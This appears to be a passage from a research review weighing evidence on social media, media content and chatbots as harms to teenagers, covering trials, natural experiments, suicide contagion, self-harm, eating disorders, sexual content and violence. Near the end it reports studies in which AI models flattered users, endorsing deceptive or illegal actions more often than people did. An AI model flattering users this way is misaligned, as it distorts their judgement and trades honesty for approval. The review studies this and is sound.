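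There are a few exceptions. *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* tested a 21-day break with 82 UK pupils aged 13 to 18, mainly to see whether they would accept it. The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.2 SD. The British government also commissioned Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), in which 13-to-17-year-olds tried one of three restrictions for a month: 15 minutes a day on each platform, no social media between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., or no social media apps at all. The newspaper Sing Tao Daily reported in *英研究指青少年限用社交平台 身心及家庭生活改善* (2026) that participants' sleep, concentration and family life improved. Because the research was qualitative, it can show how teenagers experienced a restriction but not how much of any improvement the restriction caused.

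A trial in Bradford should provide much better evidence. Amy Orben, who published the 0.4% figure with Przybylski, leads it with Dan Lewer of Born in Bradford, a long-running health research programme. They plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, from ten schools according to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*. Some pupils will use an app that caps their daily time on social media for six weeks, and the others will carry on as normal. The main outcome is anxiety, but they will also measure sleep, bullying and time spent with friends and family.

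Born in Bradford scheduled the full launch of its trial for autumn 2026, after testing the methods in spring and summer. The team has not yet reported results, and the grant runs until April 2028. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN public register, *The In Real Life (IRL) Trial*, describes it as *cluster-randomised*, meaning that researchers randomly assign whole groups of pupils rather than individuals. Group assignment matters because a teenager's friends may be online even when she is not.

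### Broadband and the spread of Facebook

Natural experiments come closer to testing what happens to a whole community. Most compare places that got fast internet early with places that got it later.

Haidt and Rausch draw on a review they co-wrote of four studies on the arrival of fast internet. Afterwards, people in Germany reported worse mental health, Italian hospitals diagnosed more mental disorders, Spanish teenagers (especially girls) received more mental health diagnoses, and suicide rates rose in the United States. The harm was greatest among the young. A later American study linked broadband to suicidal behaviour among teenagers, apparently through cyberbullying and body dissatisfaction in girls and lost sleep in boys.

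These studies rely on two assumptions. The first is that places that got broadband early would otherwise have seen the same trends as places that got it late. This assumption could fail if, for example, companies laid cables first in growing cities, where young people's lives were changing for other reasons. Researchers can partly check it by comparing trends from before the cables arrived.

The other assumption, that broadband affected mental health mainly through social media, is harder to defend. Fast internet also brings games, pornography, streaming and jobs. One study of the United States from 2000 to 2008 found that broadband improved well-being and reduced suicides, and attributed this mainly to a stronger local economy. Haidt and Rausch reasonably reply that this is not evidence about social media. But the same objection applies to the studies that found harm, because gaming could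 cause lost sleep as easily as Instagram could.

A study of Facebook's early growth avoids this problem. The site opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared students' mental health before and after it reached each campus. Symptoms of mental illness increased soon after it arrived. The study mainly assumes that colleges which got Facebook early were not already heading for more distress than the others. It is probably the best causal evidence that a social network can harm a whole group of young people. But Haidt and Rausch acknowledge in a note that Facebook was then a text-based site that students used on desktop computers. It had no endless stream of short videos, and its users were adults or nearly so.

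### One person quitting, or everyone

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that most trials measure the effect of one person quitting social media (a *local* intervention), while the debate is about the effect of a whole generation joining (a *global* one). When one girl in a school quits Instagram, for example, her friends still use it.

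Let *Y*(*a*, *b*) be a girl's depression score, where *a* is 1 if she quits and 0 if she doesn't, and *b* is 1 if everyone else quits and 0 if they don't.

- Local effect: *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0)
- Global effect: *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0)

The global effect equals the local effect plus *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0), which is how much a girl who has already quit gains or loses when everyone else quits too. A trial that assigns scattered individuals to quit never observes *Y*(1, 1), so it can't estimate this extra term. Suppose a girl scores 40 while everybody is online, 39 if she quits alone and 35 if everyone quits, where lower scores are better. The trial would show an improvement of one point, but a rule that everyone obeyed would produce an improvement of five.

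Felton describes several ways other people's social media use could affect someone who has quit. Friends can show her content. If social media makes them anxious or depressed, their mood can spread to her. They may see less of her, or of one another, in person. Newspapers may print more bad news because bad news spreads easily online. Felton compares quitting alone to giving up smoking in a badly ventilated building full of smokers.

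The extra term could also have the opposite sign. A girl who quits Instagram alone may still hear about Friday's party from friends who saw the invitation there. If everyone leaves Instagram and nothing replaces it, perhaps nobody hears about the party. Her score might then be 39 after quitting alone and 42 after everyone quits, so the trial would find a benefit even though the rule did harm. Felton mostly discusses reasons trials would understate the benefits of a rule, and the students who would pay for their whole campus to leave TikTok suggest such reasons exist. But nobody has measured the extra term for teenagers' mental health.

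Most trials also ask people to stop after years of use, while a minimum age would keep children from starting. Three weeks offline may not break a girl's existing habit of comparing herself with the influencers she sees. Felton's ideal trial would encourage whole schools of children who had never used social media to stay off it for years. The Bradford trial is an improvement because it assigns groups, but most of its pupils will probably be users already, and the cap lasts only six weeks.

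Felton makes a good argument that small effects in trials don't prove social media had little effect on a generation, but acknowledges that this isn't evidence of a large effect. Felton takes no position on whether the effects in the trials are small. The broadband and Facebook studies cover whole communities, so they should capture some of what the trials miss, but they depend on the assumptions above.

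The UK's planned ban on social media for under-16s will create a much larger natural experiment. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026) announced a study that will use two decades of data to look for effects on health and well-being. Manga's *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens* (2026) reports that it will include more than 300,000 young people. As Perales warned, a ban that applies everywhere at once leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Researchers can use the long records to check whether mental health departs from its earlier trend, but they will struggle to separate the ban's effects from those of anything else that changes in the same year.

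The collective trap applies poorly to chatbots, so a trial that randomly gave individual teenagers a teen mode would miss less than a trial of quitting Instagram does. But if most students in a class take their problems to ChatGPT, a girl who doesn't may find her friends less used to listening, and only a trial that assigned whole classes or schools would detect that. Felton recommends such trials for studying widespread access to generative AI.

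## Whether particular kinds of content do harm

Studies of hours and access provide little evidence about content restrictions, so judging those restrictions requires evidence about the content itself. Most of that evidence comes from television, newspapers, games and social media, and its quality varies a lot between kinds of content.

### Suicide in a television series

On March 31, 2017, Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a 17-year-old girl who kills herself and leaves tapes blaming the people around her. The series showed her death in graphic detail, and some mental health professionals feared that viewers would imitate it. Such imitation is known as *contagion* or the *Werther effect*, after a 1774 Goethe novel that people blamed for suicides among young men. Because the episodes all came out on one day, researchers could treat the release as a natural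 experiment.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, used US death records from 2013 to 2017 to check whether the suicide rate jumped after the show's release, accounting for the existing trend and seasonal pattern. Among 10-to-17-year-olds, the rate in April 2017 was 29% higher than expected (95% confidence interval 9% to 53%). That is roughly one extra death that month for every 800,000 people of that age, which is far too rare for any trial to detect. The team found no clear change among adults. Homicides didn't change either, which makes it less likely that a general upheaval in young people's lives caused the increase.

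Other results fit poorly with contagion. Bridge's team had predicted that girls would be affected most, but the increase was clear only among boys. The rate was already above the forecast in March, when the series had been available for only one day. The team estimated 195 extra deaths by the end of the year, but 137 of them came after April, and public interest in the series had almost disappeared by July.

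Romer (2020) argued in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* that the forecast rose too little. Suicides among young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017, and if the forecast doesn't include such a rise, part of it will be mistaken for an effect of the series. After removing the trend, Romer still found an increase among boys in April, but it was no larger than the one in March.

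Bridge's team replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that Netflix had shown trailers throughout March and that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. Romer responded that Google searches about suicide did not rise until April 6, and that a trailer was unlikely to do as much harm as the series. He later analysed weekly deaths and found that the usual spring rise in suicides explained the whole increase, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings* (2022). In a 2024 letter, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, a suicide researcher in Vienna, and his colleagues rejected that analysis.

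*Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States With Release of 13 Reasons Why* (Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, 2019) estimated 66 extra suicides among males aged 10 to 19 over three months, an increase of 12%, and 37 among females, an increase of 22%. The larger percentage increase among females is closer to what contagion would predict. But the study used the same national death records as Bridge's, so it does not independently confirm an effect. The increase was also especially large for a method that the series did not show, whereas in well-documented cases of contagion people tend to copy the method.

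A Canadian study found 40 more suicides than expected in Ontario, an increase of 18%, according to *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*. The increase was about as large among people in their twenties as among teenagers, which doesn't fit the American finding that only the young were affected.

Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, looked for every relevant study. Only two studies of deaths were good enough for the main estimate, and both were about *13 Reasons Why*. Their combined results showed an 18% increase in suicides. Two of the reviewers had led those studies, and the review found signs of publication bias. The series may well have contributed to some deaths, but the early rise in March leaves doubt. Netflix eventually cut the suicide scene for viewers of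 every age. That was sensible even on uncertain evidence, because viewers lost so little.

### Methods, glamour and stories of coping

The evidence on news reports is firmer. Niederkrotenthaler's 2021 review cites an earlier meta-analysis in which suicides rose by 8% to 18% in the one to two months after reports of a celebrity's suicide. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which detailed reports of a particular method led to more suicides by that method. A seasonal rise or a recession can't easily explain this pattern, because either would affect other methods too.

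Some stories seem to protect people from suicide. In *Is the narrative the message?*, suicides fell after reports about people who had coped with a suicidal crisis, rose after reports with harmful features, and barely changed after reports with neither. Researchers call the protective effect the *Papageno effect*. The same paper describes a song by the rapper Logic whose title was the number of an American helpline. Calls to the helpline increased greatly, and suicides fell during the periods when people discussed the song most on social media. These studies compare periods rather than people, so something else that happened in the same weeks could explain the changes.

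The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention have turned such findings into guidelines for journalists, often called *safe messaging*. The two organizations advise journalists to say where to find help, give accurate facts and report stories of coping. They advise against describing the method or the place, romanticising the death, presenting suicide as a solution or attributing it to a single cause.

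Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 studies from 11 countries on what happened after guidelines of this kind came out. News reports became 33% more likely to follow the advice against describing the method. Only three of the studies measured suicides, and their pooled estimate was a 3% fall, with a confidence interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. The guidelines change what journalists write, but we don't yet know whether they prevent suicides.

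A more drastic policy would be to say nothing about suicide. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) describes a study of Detroit in which suicides among young women fell while the city had no newspapers for 286 days. Silence may therefore work for newspapers, which turn no one away by not covering suicide, but it is a poor model for a chatbot. A girl who tells a chatbot that she wants to die already has the thought, and refusing to discuss it leaves her alone with it again.

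The guidelines suggest a better reply. The chatbot would give her no method and would not agree that her death would solve anything or teach her classmates a lesson. It would ask what had happened, tell her that people get through such crises, and direct her to a helpline and to someone she trusts. This extrapolates from guidelines for journalists writing for large audiences. The guidelines have no age limit, so they support the same reply to a 30-year-old.

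### Self-harm images and encouragement

In 2018 Florian Arendt and two colleagues surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 twice, a month apart. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*, 43% had seen self-harm on Instagram. Those who had seen it by the first survey were more likely to report harming themselves at the second, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier self-harm. Almost a third of those who had seen it said they had copied it.

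Most of the viewers said they had come across the images by accident, which seems to count against the idea that people already at risk had gone looking for them. But Instagram chooses posts partly by what a user has looked at before, so someone in distress may see many more of these images without searching for them. Everyone in the study was an adult, and the researchers recruited people through gaming websites and told them that the survey was partly about suicide, which may have attracted people with a personal interest in the subject.

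Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard (2026), in *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes*, followed 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22 for a year and asked about websites that encouraged suicide, self-injury, or starving and vomiting to lose weight. Among participants who had not recently injured themselves at the start, about 26% of those who reported exposure to such sites in both surveys had recently injured themselves a year later, compared with 10% of those who reported none. These figures adjust for earlier depression, anxiety and other problems.

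The difference is large, but the order of events is unclear. The second survey asked about websites seen in the past year and self-injury in the past two weeks, so some participants may have started injuring themselves before they visited the sites. Participants who reported the sites only in the first survey did not have a significantly higher risk, although there were just 176 of them. "Not recently" meant not in the past two weeks, so some people with a long history of self-injury would have counted as not self-injuring at the start.

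The reasons people gave for visiting are useful whichever came first. Those who kept going back were more likely to have said they were embarrassed to ask anyone or knew nobody offline who could answer. These people are the most likely to turn to such a site if a chatbot refuses to talk about self-harm at all.

Surveys that ask people how online content affected them have produced very different results. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* (Robinson, La Sala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,549 people aged 15 and over. Of those with a history of self-harm, 17% said they had harmed themselves because of something they had seen. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 people, and 77% of those with such a history said self-harm content had led them to harm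 themselves more severely. The two surveys asked different questions of different samples, and neither figure is a safe estimate for teenagers in general.

Robinson's survey also shows why banning the whole subject could backfire. Of the 145 people who had posted about self-harm or suicide, 32% said that doing so had stopped them from harming themselves, while 26% said it had increased their desire to. These studies justify blocking encouragement, instructions and graphic images, but not blocking conversations in which someone describes what they are going through.

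### Body image and eating disorders

Researchers can run experiments with pictures of idealised bodies because nearly everyone sees such pictures anyway. Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023), in *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, showed 226 people Instagram images for three minutes. Those who saw conventionally ideal bodies became less satisfied with their own, and those who saw a wider range of bodies became more satisfied.

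Meta-analyses disagree about how much seeing thin models affects body satisfaction. *Gender differences in gaze patterns to Instagram influencer body parts* (2026) cites one of 77 studies, which found that women who saw thin models were 0.28 standard deviations (SD) less satisfied with their bodies. *Have You Taken the A4 Challenge?* describes another, which found an average increase in dissatisfaction of only 0.03 SD. In that meta-analysis, dissatisfaction rose by 0.34 SD among people at risk of an eating disorder but fell by 0.03 SD in general samples.

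These last figures are compatible. If one viewer in six is at risk and becomes 0.34 SD more dissatisfied, while the other five become 0.03 SD less dissatisfied, the average increase is about 0.03 SD. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that the pictures were harmless.

These experiments last only minutes, so they can't show whether the effects persist. Someone who feels worse about her body after looking at models may forget about it within hours, or she may see similar pictures every day until the feeling becomes permanent. Expectancy effects are also a risk, since participants may report feeling worse because they think they are supposed to. The experiments also can't show directly whether such pictures cause eating disorders, because no researcher could ethically try to cause one.

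Much less research has tested effects on eating disorders themselves. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a 2026 review of research on TikTok, found 22 experimental studies but only two articles that tested symptoms of eating disorders. In both, people who watched videos about eating, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, had worse symptoms afterwards, ranging from preoccupation with weight to urges to vomit. One followed participants for nine weeks and found that those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restricting food. The videos may therefore make symptoms worse and also attract people who already have them.

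Another 2026 review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, found that most studies surveyed people only once and that few followed them over time or recruited patients. Even experiments with openly pro-anorexia videos have tended to avoid minors. For example, Blackburn and Hogg (2024) recruited women aged 18 to 28 for *#ForYou?*.

Small differences in the material can also change the result. *A Review of Food-Related Social Media and Its Relationship to Body Image* (2025) describes an experiment in which photos of low-calorie food increased women's intentions to eat in a disordered way in one sample but not in a second. The photos did not make women in either sample feel worse about their bodies. This experiment gives little support for a filter that blocks all pictures of low-calorie food.

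Teen modes mostly restrict other content, such as a 1,000-calorie diet plan written for one person. A chatbot can also praise the user for sticking to the plan, adjust it and suggest what to skip tomorrow. Experiments with photos of strangers don't test the effects of such personal advice. Mitchell's study of websites is more relevant, since it included sites that urged people to starve or vomit. Of participants without recent disordered eating at the start, about 12% of those who reported harmful sites in both surveys had it a year later, compared with 5% of those who reported none, though the order of events is unclear, as it was for self-injury.

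The case for withholding crash diet plans from teenagers therefore depends on plausible reasoning from related evidence, and on how dangerous eating disorders are. The case is reasonable, because a healthy 15-year-old loses almost nothing without such a plan. The evidence for restricting ordinary talk about food, exercise or clothes is much weaker.

### Sexual content

Many studies have examined pornography and adolescents, but most cannot show cause and effect. *Pornography in everyday life and sexual education among adolescents* (2025), a German survey report, notes that a recent review of 166 studies contains only correlations, which often contradict each other. Teenagers who watched more pornography had worse school marks in some studies and better marks in others.

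Few studies follow the same people over time. *Is exposure to online misogyny associated with mental health outcomes* (2026) looked for any that linked pornography or online sexual harassment to the later mental health of girls and young women, and found six, with 7,379 participants in total. *Sexual Well-Being of Young People in Times of Widespread Pornography Use* (2026) reports that some young people in such studies develop a pornography habit they struggle to control, and that this was more common among those who started before age 11. But it also cites a nationally representative Swedish study that found mostly positive effects, and concludes that the overall impact is still unknown.

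Children who first see pornography at 10 probably differ from those who first see it at 15 in other ways, such as how closely their parents supervise them, so seeing it early may not be what causes later problems. *Pornography use and its association with risk taking sexual behaviours* (Murphy, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a single survey of 5,277 Irish teenagers, and a taste for risk could explain some or all of any link between pornography and unprotected sex in that survey.

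Others are more confident about harm. *Impact of pornography consumption on children and adolescents* (2025) argues that pornography shapes young people's ideas about sex before those ideas are settled, dulls their emotional responses and takes time from schoolwork. The first claim is plausible. In a British survey cited by the 2026 research protocol on sexual well-being, 55% of men aged 18 to 25 said pornography had been their main source of sex education.

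A randomised trial could help to settle the matter, but nobody should run one, because researchers would have to give sexual material to a random half of a group of 14-year-olds. That would be wrong even if it did them no measurable harm. Most of the case for the restriction rests on the same judgement, since if it is wrong for a researcher to give a child pornography, it is also wrong for a company to do so.

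Megan Garcia makes the same kind of argument when she compares a chatbot's sexual messages with an adult's. A child can't properly consent to such an exchange. Adults have a duty not to start or continue one, and a company whose product plays the other person has the same duty.

Moral arguments have also justified plenty of bad censorship, including of books that helped gay teenagers understand themselves, which is a good reason to keep the rule narrow. The duty not to take part in sexual roleplay with a 14-year-old doesn't imply a duty to hide facts about contraception, consent or sexual orientation, and a filter that blocks those facts does harm of its own. The duty also gives less support to a ban on innocent romance. The main worry there is [emotional attachment to the chatbot](#), which needs separate evidence.

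A company that restricts sexual content for moral reasons should say so. If it claims that science has established the harm, critics can point to the contradictory studies and make a sound rule look unfounded.

### Violence

Decades of research can settle little when the effect is small, as with violent video games. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* cites a 2018 meta-analysis of studies that followed players over time, in which Prescott and colleagues found that playing violent games was positively related to aggressive behaviour. It also cites a larger meta-analysis of experiments and surveys, which concluded that the games are a cause of aggression.

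Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and also found a positive correlation of 0.059, or about 0.35% of the variance in aggression. They doubt that the games do meaningful harm and note that the experimental research suffers from publication bias.

Researchers who believe that violent video games increase aggression don't claim that the effect is big. Greitemeyer (2019), in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, writes that the typical effect is "not large" and that some studies should therefore be expected to miss it. This is statistically correct, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because a study that finds no effect counts for little against it. The remaining dispute is largely about whether a correlation of 0.06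 is causal and whether it is large enough to matter.

Laboratory studies of violent games have the same weakness as those of body image. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) suspected that earlier experiments had mostly measured *priming*, in which violent ideas are still fresh in players' minds just after a game. They tested people before and after a much longer period of play and found no significant effect on aggression.

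This research gives little support for barring teenagers from writing bloody battle scenes with a chatbot. It has no bearing on OpenAI's limits on weapons advice for teens, because instructions for a weapon could help someone who already wants to hurt people, while a battle scene could do harm only by changing the reader.

### Ranking the categories

The table ranks kinds of content by how strongly the evidence and the severity of the harm together support restricting them, with the strongest case first. Sexual content would rank higher if the table counted moral reasons.

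| Content | Evidence that it does harm | Severity of the possible harm | Restriction it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide methods and glamorised suicide | Moderate: fairly consistent for news, disputed for fiction | Death | No methods or glamour, and always a route to help, at any age |
| Encouragement and graphic images of self-harm | Weak to moderate: large associations, unclear order of events | Injury and a higher risk of suicide | Block encouragement and images, but allow people to talk about their own distress |
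| Pro-anorexia material and crash-diet coaching | Weak to moderate: few experiments, almost none on coaching | Serious illness, sometimes fatal | Withhold plans and encouragement, but allow ordinary talk about food |
| Idealised bodies | Moderate for brief effects in vulnerable people, weak for lasting ones | Usually mild, worse for people already at risk | No appearance ratings, but no general ban on pictures or fashion |
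| Sexual content | Weak: few long-term studies, contradictory results | Uncertain, and grave where there is abuse or coercion | No sexual roleplay with minors, mainly for moral reasons, but full access to sex education |
| Fictional violence | Many studies, but a very small and contested effect | Mostly minor aggression | Little beyond ordinary age ratings |

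## What is known about chatbots themselves

Almost all the evidence in that ranking comes from media that show the same material to many people. A chatbot writes for one person, adapts to what she tells it, and can give her instructions or comfort. Findings about social media therefore apply to chatbots only where the harm would arise in the same way.

### What carries over from social media

Suppose a 15-year-old is unhappy with a photo of herself. If she posts it on Instagram, she can count the likes, read a cruel comment from a classmate and compare herself with prettier girls. If she shows it to ChatGPT, nobody else is there, but the chatbot might agree that she looks heavy, write her a diet and make the diet stricter when she asks the next day.

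| How harm could come about | On social media | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with peers | Constant, with visible likes and edited pictures | Weak, because there are no peers in the conversation |
| Bullying and approaches from strangers | Common | Mostly absent, though the chatbot itself may turn sexual |
| Lost sleep and time | Depends on hours of use | The same |
| Dependence | On a feed and the people in it | On the chatbot, which always answers and may remember past conversations |
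| Flattery | From other people, who may withhold it | From the product, in almost any conversation |
| Bad advice in a crisis | From other users | From the product, in private and fitted to the user |

Memory makes dependence on a chatbot unusual. In the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed, memory and ongoing roleplay made a companion feel like someone with a shared past. Model changes and service interruptions could then upset users as if a relationship had been damaged. A new age restriction may upset a teenager who already has a companion in the same way, which a rule applying only to new users would avoid.

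Researchers have tested flattery more directly than the other mechanisms. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2026, 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. If people approved of 40 in every 100 such actions, the models would approve of about 60. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that flattering replies made participants less willing to take responsibility or make up after a quarrel, and that they trusted the flattering models more. This is good causal evidence that flattery affects people's judgement. But the measured outcomes were about quarrels, so applying the findings to depression or self-harm is still a guess.

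There is also a little experimental evidence that artificial figures can sway teenagers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review led by the same researcher as the American study of early social media use, describes research in which adolescents took more risks when an avatar encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them. A chatbot could therefore as plausibly talk a teenager out of something dangerous as into it.

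### How many young people ask for support

Two surveys asked Americans aged 12 to 21 about using chatbots for mental health advice. In February and March 2025, 13% said they had asked a chatbot for such advice (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). That November, 19% of 1,009 respondents said they had when asked a similar question (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*).

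Nearly all of that growth seems to have been in occasional use. In the first survey, about two-thirds of those who had asked for advice did so at least once a month, which is 8.6% of everyone surveyed. In the second, 43% of those who had asked did so that often, which is 8.2% of everyone surveyed. The comparison is rough, because the questions were worded slightly differently and both samples were small, but it provides no evidence that more young people were regularly asking chatbots for help.

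*General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) reports far less use in a much larger English survey. Only 2.7% of the pupils, mostly aged 11 to 18 and surveyed in the first half of 2025, had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The team suspects that its question produced a low figure. The American surveys asked people who used AI whether they had ever turned to it for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. The English survey asked pupils where they had sought mental health support, and listed chatbots next to counsellors and specialist services. A boy who had once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would probably say yes to the American question but not report it in the English survey.

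Other surveys use even broader terms. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The Common Sense Media figure that Torney gave the Senate was 72%. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* that such numbers may reflect different definitions rather than a disagreement about the facts. The 72% is poor support for a rule on emotional dependence, because it is based on the broadest definition and emotional dependence is a much narrower problem.

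### What users say about the help

In the second American survey, 92% of those who had asked for advice found it helpful, almost the same as in the first. Two-thirds chose "somewhat helpful" and a quarter chose "very helpful". In England, 56% of users called the support helpful, 31% neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 13% unhelpful.

The answer options probably explain part of the gap between 92% and 56%. The American survey had two favourable options, one unfavourable option and no neutral one. A teenager who thought the advice was all right but made no difference had to choose between "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful", and many would pick the first out of politeness. The English figure is therefore a better guide to how many users felt a real benefit, though neither figure shows that anyone's mental health improved.

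In the English survey, 92% of the 662 pupils who had used a chatbot for support had also had help from somewhere else that year, such as friends, school or health services. Only 52 had relied on chatbots alone. So if every chatbot had refused to discuss mental health, most of these pupils would still have had other help. But 63% of users wanted more support than they were getting, and a refusal would have left them with less. A blanket refusal would be most likely to hurt the 52 who relied on chatbots alone, and an average over all users would hide that harm.

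In the second American survey, 63% of users had told nobody about these conversations, and only 16% had told a parent, teacher, doctor or other trusted adult. Privacy is probably one reason teenagers ask a chatbot at all, but it also means that when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, usually no adult knows about the conversation and can correct it.

### Loneliness, distress and which comes first

In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. The researchers warned that reverse causation or confounding could explain this. Reverse causation is plausible because six in ten participants said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and a chatbot is just as easy to reach. In-person friendship also still seems common, since about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong friendship in person.

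Confounding is likely to be severe because teenagers who seek support from chatbots had more troubles to begin with. In England, they were more likely to be depressed or anxious, to have harmed themselves, to feel lonely often and to have gone without enough food. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, another cross-sectional survey, found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more anxious and more dependent on AI. Comparing these teenagers with their classmates and adjusting only for age and sex would make almost any chatbot look harmful.

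The purpose of use matters at least as much as the amount. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it to learn and explore were less depressed, anxious and lonely. The same confounding problems apply here, so the study doesn't show that using AI to learn reduces loneliness. But if the two groups differ this much, measuring only hours of chatbot use will mix them together, as Mansfield's group feared.

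Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people, none of them under 18. Of those who used AI every day, 32% had at least moderate depressive symptoms, compared with 26% of the rest. After adjusting for income, education and similar differences, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms, and adjusting for social media use made no difference. Depression was associated with personal use of AI but not with use for work or school.

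The association was clear among people aged 25 to 64 but not among those aged 18 to 24, the group closest to teenagers. This is weak reassurance, because only 214 people in the youngest group used AI daily. The paper's abstract describes the association as strongest among "younger users", but the odds ratio was higher at 45 to 64 than at 25 to 44. Someone who read only the abstract could easily cite this study to support a rule on minors.

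*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) followed Chinese adolescents over time. Those who were more anxious or depressed at first tended to be more dependent on AI later, partly because they were more likely to use it to escape their feelings or find company. Teenagers who were more dependent on AI at first did not tend to become more anxious or depressed.

This is the best evidence so far on the direction of the link in minors, and it counts against the claim that dependence on AI makes teenagers ill. The study has two weaknesses, though. Huang's team used a cross-lagged panel model, which is simpler than the related model in the Manchester study and doesn't separate lasting differences between teenagers from changes within them. The team also submitted the paper in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so its participants can't have spent long with a chatbot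 of that kind. Their experience differs from that of a 14-year-old who talks every night to a companion chatbot that remembers her.

Scores on "dependence" scales are also hard to interpret. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* surveyed students three times and found no simple path from dependence to anxiety. Its scale counted feeling insecure without AI, worrying about being replaced by it, and feeling pressure to keep up with others. A student can score high on the last two without being attached to a chatbot.

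A study in *Psychological Science* points the other way. It followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for a year. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that lonely people turned to chatbots more, and that people who increased their use tended to feel lonelier afterwards. The researchers accounted for events such as break-ups and moves, but without random assignment, some unrecorded trouble could still have caused both the increased use and the loneliness. The study therefore doesn't establish the newspaper's conclusion that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier".

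The two studies could both be right, because one measured depression and anxiety and the other measured loneliness. Both found that distress leads to more use. This explains at least part of the correlation in surveys, and a rule that cut use would not relieve that part of the distress. But what the chatbots write still matters, because if unhappy teenagers are the ones who seek out these conversations, a careless reply is more likely to reach someone it can hurt.

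### What the experiments tested

The experiment most relevant to OpenAI's design rules compared two ways a chatbot can talk. In *I am here for you* (2025), Kim, Xie and Yang recruited 284 American parents, each with one child aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two short transcripts, in random order, in which a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project. In the *relational* version, the chatbot says "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the *transparent* version, it is still kind but mentions that AI has no feelings and talks about what students in general find helpful.

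The young people more often preferred the relational chatbot, and parents were more likely than their children to prefer the transparent one. On scales from 1 to 5, the young people gave these average ratings:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

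The gap in closeness was about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large next to most effects in this field. The averages give little support to Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the young people found both versions similarly helpful, and that a company could therefore make its chatbot less human without making it less useful. The gap in helpfulness was 0.41, larger than the gap in trust that they treat as a real difference.

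The transcripts also differ in content. The transparent chatbot suggests that the group may have overlooked the pupil's ideas unintentionally, while the relational one tells her that it hates what happened and has her back. Some readers may have preferred the relational chatbot because it took her side. A designer could remove either flattery or warmth and keep the other.

Most importantly, the experiment measured preference, not harm. Participants didn't use a chatbot, the problem was an ordinary bad day at school, and the researchers didn't follow up to see whether closeness turned into dependence. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people felt a stronger bond with a relational chatbot than with a plainer one after a week of use, so the first impression probably lasts at least that long. It is still unknown whether the bond harms teenagers.

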